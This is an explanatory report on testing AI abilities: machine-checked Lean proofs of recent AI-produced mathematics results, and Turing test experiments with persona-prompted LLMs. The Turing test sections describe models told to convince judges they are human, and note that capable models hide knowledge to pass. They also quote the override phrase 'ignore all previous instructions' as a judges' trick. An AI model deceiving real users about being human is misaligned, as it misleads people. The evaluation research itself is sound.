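*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) concludes that agents can already do a large part of routine theoretical research, at least in the five areas of optimisation theory and physical science that it tried. It reports that groups of agents needed only weeks to produce research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in these areas. But the researchers estimate that a full review of the output would take them months, so the conclusion is based on work they have not yet fully checked. The formal proofs are easier to check because a program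 can verify every step.

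## Computer science results that a machine can verify

Formal proof suits theoretical computer science, which studies what computers can and cannot do efficiently. In experimental machine learning, a claim that a method works depends on the data, the settings and an honest account of what the code did. Most of the faults auditors found in machine-written papers concerned one of these. The correctness of a theorem or an exact algorithm depends on none of them, so a reader can verify it without trusting the author.

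### Checking a faster way to multiply matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers. When the school method multiplies two 2×2 matrices, A and B, each of the four entries of the result C is a sum of two products, such as c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. That makes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

- m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
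- m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

Additions and subtractions then give the four entries:

- c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇
- c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅
- c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄
- c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆

Anyone can check this by multiplying out the brackets. For c₁₂, m₃ + m₅ = a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, leaving a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is the correct value.

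Saving one multiplication matters because the entries can be matrices. A program can cut a large matrix into four blocks, apply the seven formulas to the blocks, and treat each smaller product the same way. Doubling the matrix size then requires seven times as many multiplications instead of eight, so the number for n×n matrices grows as n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.807, instead of n³. For two 1024×1024 matrices, the total falls from 1,073,741,824 to 282,475,249, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

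AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which LLMs repeatedly rewrite programs and software scores each version. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs when applied twice (Kasanmascheff, *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*). When the new scheme is applied repeatedly to n×n matrices, the number of multiplications grows as n^(log₄ 48), or about n^2.792. For 1024×1024 matrices, it would take 48⁵ = 254,803,968 multiplications, about 10% fewer than Strassen's. Theorists already had methods with an exponent near 2.37, but those are faster only for matrices far too large to occur in practice.

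Checking the 4×4 scheme by hand would be tedious, but a short program can do it. For each of the 48 products, the scheme lists how much of each entry of A goes into the first bracket (u), how much of each entry of B goes into the second (v), and how much of the product goes into each entry of C (w). The scheme is correct if, for every choice of an entry i of A, j of B and k of C,

u₁(i)v₁(j)w₁(k) + … + u₄₈(i)v₄₈(j)w₄₈(k) = T(i, j, k)

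where T is 1 if the product of those two entries belongs in that entry of C, and 0 otherwise. Each matrix has 16 entries, so there are 16³ = 4,096 equations, and T is 1 in 64 of them. A computer using exact arithmetic can test them all in well under a second. The test does not involve AlphaEvolve's reasoning at all, so a persuasive explanation can't rescue a wrong scheme.

The test also doesn't show whether 47 multiplications would be enough. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) illustrates the difference between checking a solution and proving that it is the best one, using a search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route in March 2003, and anyone with the data could add up its length. Proving that no shorter route existed took another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer.

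### What a Lean proof establishes

A claim about every possible algorithm usually needs a proof, and mistakes can go unnoticed in a long proof, as in a long experiment. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The author writes definitions, a formal statement of the theorem, and a proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier steps and the axioms. Lean can also list those axioms, so readers can see whether the author assumed something that should have been proved.

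LLMs have become good at writing proofs that a machine can check. In 2022, Marcus predicted that AI would still be unable in 2029 to convert arbitrary proofs from the literature into this form. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had done so for Fermat's Last Theorem, working largely on its own for 11 days. Converting one proof doesn't show that AI can convert arbitrary ones, but this proof is an unusually hard example.

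Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but that statement may not match the claim in words. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a Lean file defined "prime" to include every odd number, Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, since every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Somebody therefore has to read the definitions and the statement, though not the whole proof. For ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that this meant reading twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages.

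Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the result is new or important. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had instead found solutions that other people had already published, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

As a test of AI ability, a valid proof's most serious weakness is that it doesn't show who or what produced it. The same file could come from one agent in an afternoon, from thousands of agents at enormous cost, or from an agent guided by an expert.

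### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results from an unnamed internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that many of the proofs have Lean versions and that the average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports, using figures from the company's repository, that OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems and released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results.

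One of the computer science results lowered the upper bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication from about 2.37 to 2.25. Another was a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. If the conjecture is true, the known approximation methods for many optimisation problems are the best that any fast algorithm can achieve, unless P = NP.

OpenAI consulted a panel of mathematicians about how to release the work, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel did not endorse the findings. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts because of what Xataka describes as a sign error. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). A tired referee can easily overlook a sign error, but Lean would have rejected the step.

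OpenAI also told reporters that nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt. Lean can't check this claim about the process. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who advised people to treat the claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

### Two proofs about the permanent

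The most important claim of late November concerns the determinant and the permanent, two matrix formulas that differ only in some of their signs. For a 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, both are sums of many more products, over six billion for a 13×13 matrix. There is a fast way to compute the determinant, but nobody has found one for the permanent, and in 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists.

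*VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, states the exact claim. An algebraic circuit is a calculation that starts from variables and constants and uses only addition and multiplication. VP is the class of polynomial families, with one polynomial for each n, that have circuits whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of n. VNP contains sums of such polynomials over exponentially many settings of some extra variables to 0 or 1. The permanent is among the hardest members of VNP, so proving that it has no small circuits also proves that the two classes differ.

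Anthropic published a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI published its own about six hours later. Anthropic's shows that the permanent of an n×n matrix needs a circuit of size at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c > 0. OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker. Anthropic's bound grows faster than any fixed power of n. If c is 1 and logarithms are to base 2, the bound is n^((log n)^(1/3)), which equals n² when n is 256 and n³ when n is about 134 million. The power keeps rising, though very slowly. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the true requirement could still be far higher than either bound.

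Even so, this was a very large advance. Of the August results, Aaronson had been most excited in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* by a lower bound for the same problem of order n² log log n, which is barely more than the number of entries in the matrix.

NDTV quotes Anthropic's documentation: "No human mathematician has checked the proof." Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independently written checking programs had accepted it. Having two separate proofs adds some confidence, since both companies would have to have missed any mistranslation of the statement. However, Aaronson thinks the two proofs use similar techniques (*I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026).

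Neither proof settles P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. A limit on algebraic circuits does not automatically apply to ordinary programs, which can do things the circuits may not be able to do. Fortnow and Aaronson both accept the November result and disagree only about what will follow it. Fortnow concludes that P versus NP remains "far out of reach for man or machine". A day later, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that for the first time he felt a proof was not far off.

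### The exponent of matrix multiplication

On 24 November OpenAI claimed to have found the exact limit on how far Strassen's speedup of matrix multiplication can be taken. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the smallest power such that some method multiplies n×n matrices in roughly n^ω steps. It is at least 2, because the result has n² entries. OpenAI had shown in October that ω is at most 9/4, and in the new paper it argues that ω is also at least 9/4.

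The Russian article *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) outlines the proof, which works by contradiction. It starts from a different task, checking that none of several separate lists contains a repeated item. ω can't be below 9/4, because then the networks that perform this task could be made smaller than their known minimum size. More precisely, any method of multiplying n×n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted. For 4×4 matrices this gives a minimum of only 12, which is too low to show whether anyone can beat AlphaEvolve's 48.

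This paper also has a formal statement that doesn't match its claim in words. The paper allows methods that use division, but the Lean version covers only methods without it. Strassen showed in the 1970s that division saves no multiplications in problems of this kind over infinite number systems such as the real numbers, so the gap is probably small. But a reader told only that "the paper has a Lean proof" would not know about the gap.

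Kasanmascheff reports that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims ω is exactly 2, which contradicts OpenAI's claim. Aaronson accepts OpenAI's claim, and he assumes any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless evidence appears against it. The companies' record with Lean makes that assumption reasonable, but the record is weaker support for a manuscript without a Lean version.

### Other claims from October and November

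In the problem 3-SAT, a computer must find yes-or-no values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. The exponential time hypothesis is that the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially with n. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had disproved the hypothesis. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, were helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis. Hundreds of studies rely on it, so wrongly accepting or rejecting a disproof could seriously mislead other research.

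The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies, roughly, that quantum computers have no enormous advantage over classical computers in answering yes-or-no questions about random data, as measured by the number of times the computer looks at the data. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) describes a claimed proof that the company Physical Superintelligence produced using an unreleased Anthropic model. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, treats the conjecture as settled. The proof has a Lean version but had not gone through ordinary peer review.

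Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The method uses no random choices and runs in time proportional to the size of the network. Finding such a method had been an open problem for decades. The researchers said that AI alone had generated the main ideas, and that they had then verified and simplified the argument.

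### Who chose the problems, and how many attempts failed

| Claim | Who gave the model the problem | Failed attempts | Who wrote the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| October manuscripts | OpenAI | About 4,000 problems led to 722 manuscripts | The model; people edited at least one text |
| VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic) | Not reported | No count reported | Claude |
| ω = 9/4, lower bound | Not reported | No count reported | Unnamed OpenAI model |
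| Exponential time hypothesis | Not reported | No count reported | Not reported |
| Aaronson–Ambainis | David Turturean, a researcher at the company | No count reported; proof found on the third day | Not reported |
| Minimum spanning trees | Not reported | No count reported | Three researchers |

Regardless of who typed the prompts, people came up with the best-known of these questions and had spent decades establishing that they were worth answering. The results are therefore not evidence against the finding that research questions were poorly chosen in the shadow evaluations.

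The missing attempt counts matter here because readers need them to estimate how likely the system is to solve the next problem, and at what cost. Unlike in peer review, they don't affect confidence in a proof, because a system can't get a false theorem past Lean by trying many times.

The research organisation Epoch AI measured this with FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two within a fixed budget. The headline "AI solves two open problems" would be accurate, but a mathematician would need to know that the model failed on 97% of them to judge what to expect on a problem of their own. The exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate on similar problems runs from about 0.4% to 10%. Open problems also vary a great deal in difficulty, since many experts have tried and failed to solve some of them, while others have had little attention.

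OpenAI's October figures, 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems, look better than Epoch's, but the model and the problems were different. The 9% ratio is also not a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, a family can contain several results, and some proofs without Lean versions may be wrong. If the unsuccessful problems also took the advertised three hours each, the average would be about 32 hours per family, and failed attempts may well run longer than successful ones.

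A test is fairest when outsiders choose the problems and the developer reports on all of them. First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, did this with ten unpublished problems from mathematicians' own research. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says the company ran an internal model on all ten. The company first claimed six solutions and then withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. Readers therefore know how many problems the model was given, though ten are too few for a precise estimate of its success rate.

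### A correct proof and a good paper

In September 2025 Aaronson wrote that AI "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper", at least not a correct and good one (quoted in Willison, 2025). Fourteen months later, Claude was the sole author of the paper on VP and VNP. The paper has about 70 pages and 73,000 lines of Lean, according to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*. If the proof holds, the paper meets the "correct" part of Aaronson's condition.

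It is less certain whether these are good papers, because a paper should also explain the result and credit earlier work. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* reports that OpenAI itself describes its manuscripts as raw research output, not finished academic papers. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses a result that extends his own work. He presumes the proof is correct because of the Lean version, but he found the accompanying account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque", with a leap of intuition at the crucial step. Impagliazzo told AFP that the thought process behind a solution is often more valuable than the solution.

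This also affects the uptake bar, since specialists can cite a theorem they do not understand but will struggle to extend its method. The longest record of uptake so far is for OpenAI's disproof, in May 2026, of a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Independent mathematicians checked the proof. By August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported that the proof had already inspired further work in both fields, although this is the developer's own assessment.

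## Running a Turing test

No program can check a conversation the way Lean checks a proof, so tests of conversation usually rely on a human judge. The mathematician Alan Turing described the best-known of these tests, the imitation game, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

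To pass this version, a machine has to fool interrogators as often as the men do. If the men succeed in 30% of games, so must the machine. The figure people usually quote comes from a forecast in the same paper that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. A machine could fulfil this forecast while losing 70% of its games. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that it was a separate prediction, not Turing's criterion for success.

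Turing did not say whether the judges should be experts, how much they should know about the other players, or what they should gain from a correct answer. Anyone who runs the test has to decide these things, and the same model can pass or fail depending on what they choose.

### Choosing the format and the people

In the simplest version, a judge chats with one partner and says whether it is a person or a machine. The score depends partly on how suspicious the judge is, since a judge who calls every partner human will pass every machine. The tester also has to measure how often judges call real people human. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reports five-minute chats of this kind, in which judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real people human more often.

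A three-party Turing test largely removes this problem, because the judge chats with a person and a machine at the same time and even a trusting judge can pick only one as the person. The judge can also compare their answers to the same question, which probably makes the machine's task harder. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that judges in earlier three-party tests identified the machine more than 90% of the time, though those tests used older LLMs. Tests can also involve larger groups. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes group discussions among 17 people and 19 LLMs in which every person and model was both judge and respondent. The models still sometimes passed for human.

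The judge's relationship to the human witness (the person competing with the machine) also affects the result. Two students at the same university can ask each other about lunch on campus, but two strangers online have less shared knowledge to ask about. Wellyanto and colleagues tested whether a machine could pass for one particular person in front of people who know that person. They built an LLM system that drew on ten years of one researcher's private messages. Of 20 friends and colleagues who chatted with both the system and the real researcher, 13 correctly picked the researcher. The sample was too small to tell whether they did better than guessing (p = 0.26). Earlier work that Wellyanto and colleagues cite found that such imitations did far worse with acquaintances than with strangers.

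The judges also had to keep their questions to a set topic in each round, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, because a question like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" would end the game at once. This limit keeps the game interesting but rules out the judges' best questions.

Another choice is whether to offer prize money. In the rounds of this game with only human players, the judge and the real target split $10 if the judge was right, and the impersonator took all of it otherwise. As in Turing's original arrangement, one witness wanted to be recognised. Without a prize, a human witness can answer so carelessly that the judge picks the machine even though it did little to seem human. Jones and Bergen gave their student participants course credit and paid the others. They suggest that rewarding accuracy might produce better judges, but they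 did not test this.

### Two experiments with five-minute chats

People who say that AI has passed the Turing test most often cite experiments by Jones and Bergen. The first two appeared in a 2025 preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, and the full paper followed in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in May 2026. Jones and Bergen preregistered both experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

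The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played four rounds as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two chats side by side and had up to five minutes. Messages could be no longer than 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies according to their length so that their speed would not reveal which witness was the machine. The median game had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

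Three of the machines were LLMs (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B), and the fourth was Eliza, a pattern-matching program from 1966. All the LLMs received the rules of the game, some recent news, and an instruction to convince the judge that they were human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a persona prompt telling them to write as a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this prompt and these two models after trying five prompts and seven LLMs.

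The win rate is the share of rounds in which the judge picked the machine as the human. The table shows the counts for each group, and the last two columns show the totals for both groups.

| Machine | Students | Prolific workers | Overall win rate | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 74 of 107 | 111 of 147 | 72.8% | 7.3 |
| LLaMa, persona | 49 of 108 | 90 of 139 | 56.3% | 2.0 |
| LLaMa, no persona | 14 of 53 | 33 of 70 | 38.2% | −2.6 |
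| GPT-4.5, no persona | 18 of 65 | 32 of 76 | 35.5% | −3.5 |
| Eliza | 11 of 60 | 20 of 73 | 23.3% | −6.2 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 9 of 54 | 18 of 71 | 21.6% | −6.4 |

The z column measures how far a result lies from what guessing would produce. If every judge tossed a coin, a machine would win about half of its n games, with a standard deviation of √n/2, so

z = (wins − n/2) / (√n/2)

For GPT-4.5 with the persona, n is 254, so guessing would give about 127 wins with a standard deviation of 7.97. It won 185, so z = (185 − 127)/7.97 = 7.3. By convention, a result is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which guessing produces about 5% of the time. The formula treats the verdicts as independent, which is roughly right for the persona models, since no judge was meant to face the same one twice.

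LLaMa's widely quoted overall win rate of 56% is barely statistically significant (z = 1.97), and it is misleading because it averages two different results and describes neither well. LLaMa won 65% of its games with Prolific workers and 45% with students. If the two groups were really the same, a gap that wide would arise by chance in only about one in 400 experiments. Jones and Bergen tested the groups separately and found that LLaMa clearly beat the human witnesses among the Prolific workers and roughly matched them among the students.

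### What counts as passing

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if judges are not significantly better than chance at picking the person. Both persona models met this standard in both groups. GPT-4.5 would have passed even without the persona if the passing mark were Turing's forecast, which requires a win rate of only 30%.

Eliza, a program from the 1960s, nearly reaches that mark too, so the mark is a very weak test of a modern program. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Large language models pass the Turing test*, one commenter argued that the forecast had come true, and another replied that by that definition Eliza would have passed in 1966. Eliza's overall rate of 23% is a little too low for that, but its rate among Prolific workers was 27%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 39%.

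The parity standard has a different weakness, which is that it's easier to meet in a small experiment. Without the persona, LLaMa won 47% of its games with Prolific workers and GPT-4.5 won 42%. Neither rate was significantly below 50%, but each came from fewer than 80 games. More games might well have shown that judges could tell these machines from people. Jones and Bergen don't count these results as a robust pass, because the same two systems clearly failed with the students.

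A win rate well above 50% is hard to interpret. Judges who chose GPT-4.5 over a real person 73% of the time had noticed some difference between the two but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Reversing all their verdicts would have identified the human 73% of the time. On a strict reading of "indistinguishable", the model therefore failed. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so one real person might beat another well over half the time. They think the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a person and how badly it fits the judge's idea of a machine. They also note that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

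### What Eliza's score says about the judges

Eliza served as a check on the judges. If a machine's win rate is near 50%, it could be very convincing, or judges could have clicked at random to finish quickly and collect their pay. The judges chose the person over Eliza in 77% of games, so they can't all have been guessing.

Some of the judges may have been guessing. If one group always spotted Eliza and the rest guessed at random, the guessers would account for about 47% of the verdicts. That estimate is probably too high, because some judges gave reasons for choosing Eliza, including one who wrote that an AI would not be so rude. Guessing pulls every win rate towards 50%, so it could make a slightly unconvincing machine seem as convincing as a person. It can't explain GPT-4.5's win rate, which is far above 50%.

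GPT-4o without a persona did no better than Eliza, a far less capable program, so lack of ability can hardly be the explanation. Judges in 2024 and 2025 had often come across chatbots that were polite, fluent and eager to help, and a model that writes in its usual manner probably matches what they expect of a machine.

This also explains why the persona prompt helped so much, raising GPT-4.5's win rate from 35.5% to 72.8% and LLaMa's from 38.2% to 56.3%. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so. Jones and Bergen argue that a pass with a persona prompt is still a pass, since every AI system needs instructions and developers could train the same behaviour into a model. That is fair if the question is whether a stranger online might be a machine. But choosing the right character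 was part of the task, and people did it. A report of the result should therefore list the persona prompt as human help, just as a report on an AI-written paper should say if a person chose the topic.

### Which questions exposed the machines

Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had in mind when he suggested chess and arithmetic. When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style (27%), such as a typo, or how smoothly the conversation went (23%).

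Judges were most accurate when they did something odd, like hitting random keys, or tried a known trick for overriding a model's instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". They were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences. A model can easily answer a question about being in love, for example, because it was trained on many descriptions of it. The more reliable reasons for a verdict included how a witness handled direct questions and its ignorance of something any AI should know. Because such ignorance suggested that the witness was human, a capable model has to hide some of what it knows to pass.

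Few judges used the odd tactics, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Jones and Bergen did not assign tactics at random, so they can't tell whether the tactics or the judges' skill explains the results. The students, for instance, asked more logic and maths questions than the Prolific workers, but were also more accurate with nearly every other tactic.

In the forum discussion, a commenter who tried the public version of the test opened with a direct question: "Hi, how many words are there in this sentence?" One witness answered 8 and repeated it when asked if it was sure. The other correctly answered 9 and, when asked the same thing, replied with a puzzled "yes?". The commenter easily picked out the human. This was one game against an unidentified model, and miscounting words is the sort of mistake that later models tend to stop making. But it suggests that a judge who knows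 how LLMs fail can do better by testing for those failures than by making small talk.

### Longer chats and better judges

Critics of these experiments most often complain that five minutes is too short and that the judges were amateurs. Jones and Bergen answer the first complaint with a third preregistered experiment, in which 205 Prolific workers played 396 games that all lasted the full 15 minutes. The median conversation had 22 messages. Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then.

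| Machine | Wins | Win rate | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persona | 89 of 150 | 59.3% | 2.3 |
| LLaMa, persona | 84 of 151 | 55.6% | 1.4 |
| Eliza | 16 of 95 | 16.8% | −6.5 |

Both LLMs passed under the parity standard. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was borderline significant, with a p-value of 0.05 after Jones and Bergen corrected for running several tests.

This shows that the original result did not depend on rushing the judges, but extra time may still help them. Among Prolific workers, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% in the short games to 56% in the long ones, and Eliza's fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop alone could be chance, but both are in the direction one would expect if extra time helps the judge. In the five-minute experiments, judges who talked to LLaMa for longer were also more accurate. However, the number of messages in the 15-minute games had no measurable effect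 on accuracy. GPT-5's 59% is also well below GPT-4.5's 76% with Prolific workers, but the model and the time limit both changed, so it is unclear which caused the difference.

In Jones and Bergen's exit surveys, judges who said they knew more about LLMs, or used chatbots more often, were not consistently better at finding the human. This is weaker evidence than the 15-minute experiment, because the judges were students and online workers. Some knew more than others, but probably few, if any, had spent years looking for flaws in these systems. Jones and Bergen accept that specialists in AI or psychology might do better, and suggest recruiting some, giving judges practice with feedback, and running tests of an hour or more.

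### The Kurzweil–Kapor rules

A much stricter design has existed since 2002, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet, and *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the amount at stake at $20,000. The rules, which Kurzweil's website published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), work as follows:

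1. A committee chooses three judges and three "human foils", who compete with one computer. The judges must not know the foils, either personally or by reputation.
2. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. Any candidate may invent a life story.
3. Each judge says whether each candidate is a human or a machine, and ranks the four from least to most human.
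4. The computer passes if at least two judges call it human and its median rank is at least as high as those of two of the three foils.

Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat on the committee or nominate someone to fill it, and those two members choose the third. The rules also exclude people who use machine intelligence to help them. An online tester now has to worry that a human witness is copying replies from a chatbot, a concern that seemed unusual in 2002.

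Two hours is eight times as long as the longest chats in Jones and Bergen's experiments, and it gives a judge time to return to earlier answers and look for contradictions. The rules leave the choice of judges to the committee's "best judgment" and don't require experts, although a committee that includes Kapor would presumably want good judges.

The bet does less to rule out luck. Suppose three judges know that one of the four candidates is a machine but can't tell which, and each guesses at random. Each judge then has a 3/4 chance of calling the computer human, and the chance that at least two do so is 84%. The ranking part is harder, and even a perfect imitation has only a somewhat better than even chance of passing it, because it has to match or beat two of three equally convincing humans. A perfect machine could therefore easily fail a single trial with three judges. The rules require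 at least three trials in a session but don't specify how many the computer has to pass.

In 2014, people reported that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. Kurzweil rejected the claim and published a transcript of his own conversation with the chatbot. He expected many dubious claims before a real pass.

### A newer model, tested in Finnish

All the LLMs in Jones and Bergen's experiments date from 2024 and 2025. Segersven and Henttonen's *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a more recent test, run in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2. The test was in Finnish, which makes up much less of a model's training data than English does, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Segersven and Henttonen therefore preregistered the prediction that judges would detect the model.

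Each of the 36 participants acted as both judge and human witness in the same session. A judge's question went to another participant and to the model, and the judge saw the two answers together. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict. Of the 36 verdicts, 17 were right and 16 were wrong. Segersven and Henttonen counted the other three as undecided because the judges had marked them as uncertain. The model passed by the preregistered standard.

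Games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions each and spent part of the time answering other people's questions and waiting for replies. The games therefore involved an amount of conversation closer to Jones and Bergen's five-minute chats than to a two-hour Kurzweil–Kapor interview. The judges came from a university's database of research volunteers and were not experts.

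The small number of verdicts is a bigger problem. Of the 33 judges who reached a verdict, 17 were correct, which gives a 95% confidence interval for accuracy from about 34% to 69%. If Finnish judges could identify the person 65% of the time, an experiment of this size would detect it only about a third of the time. The experiment also didn't include Eliza to check that the judges could spot a weak machine. The result is consistent with Jones and Bergen's, but on its own it would be poor evidence of a pass.

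The most interesting part of the experiment is the prompt, which Segersven and Henttonen had the model write itself. They gave it the same description of the game that the participants received and asked it to write instructions for a convincing player. They added only that its answers should be about as long as the human's. The model then performed roughly as well as the human witnesses, so it may have worked out for itself how to appear human, which Bergen had doubted earlier models could do. A firmer conclusion would require testing the same model with a plain prompt and with one written by a person.

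Like judges in the American experiments, many Finnish judges took slang, loose grammar or a missing comma as a sign of a human writer, and they were wrong more often than right when they relied on such cues. They did better when they asked about personal memories and tastes. Questions aimed at the known limits of LLMs seemed to work best, though with only 24 such questions this could be chance. In an earlier test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen describe, an LLM got the facts and slang of the sport right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Those judges had climbed for years, so they knew how a climber would answer.

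## Testing conversation over many turns and many days

The judges in those experiments could not come back the next day to see what the machine remembered. Over days or weeks, a conversation partner has to do things that hardly come up in 15 minutes. It has to recall what the other person said, update a fact when that person corrects it, and avoid contradicting its own earlier statements. It also has to notice and repair misunderstandings and keep track of open questions.

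A system can fail at any of these because it can no longer access the relevant text, which is a failure of memory. If it has the text but uses it badly, the failure is one of judgment, and a larger memory won't fix it.

### A task revealed piece by piece

A model's judgment can fail even in a conversation short enough for it to see every word. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took 600 tasks that a model would normally receive in one message and split each across several. In one, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The user first asks only how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, then gives the hourly rate, the target and the melting in separate messages. A model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will say three hours. The last message, about the melting, changes the answer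 to five hours, so the model has to abandon what it said.

The experiment compared three ways of giving the same task:

- the original message;
- all the pieces at once, as a list in a single message;
- at most one piece per turn, with an inexpensive LLM playing the user and choosing which piece to reveal next.

Fifteen LLMs did each task ten times in each form, producing more than 200,000 conversations. Scores were 39% lower on average when the task arrived turn by turn. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93% to 46% on writing database queries and from 97% to 73% on writing code. Scores fell even though a model could make several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct. When the reworded task arrived all at once as a list, models kept 95% of their original scores, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

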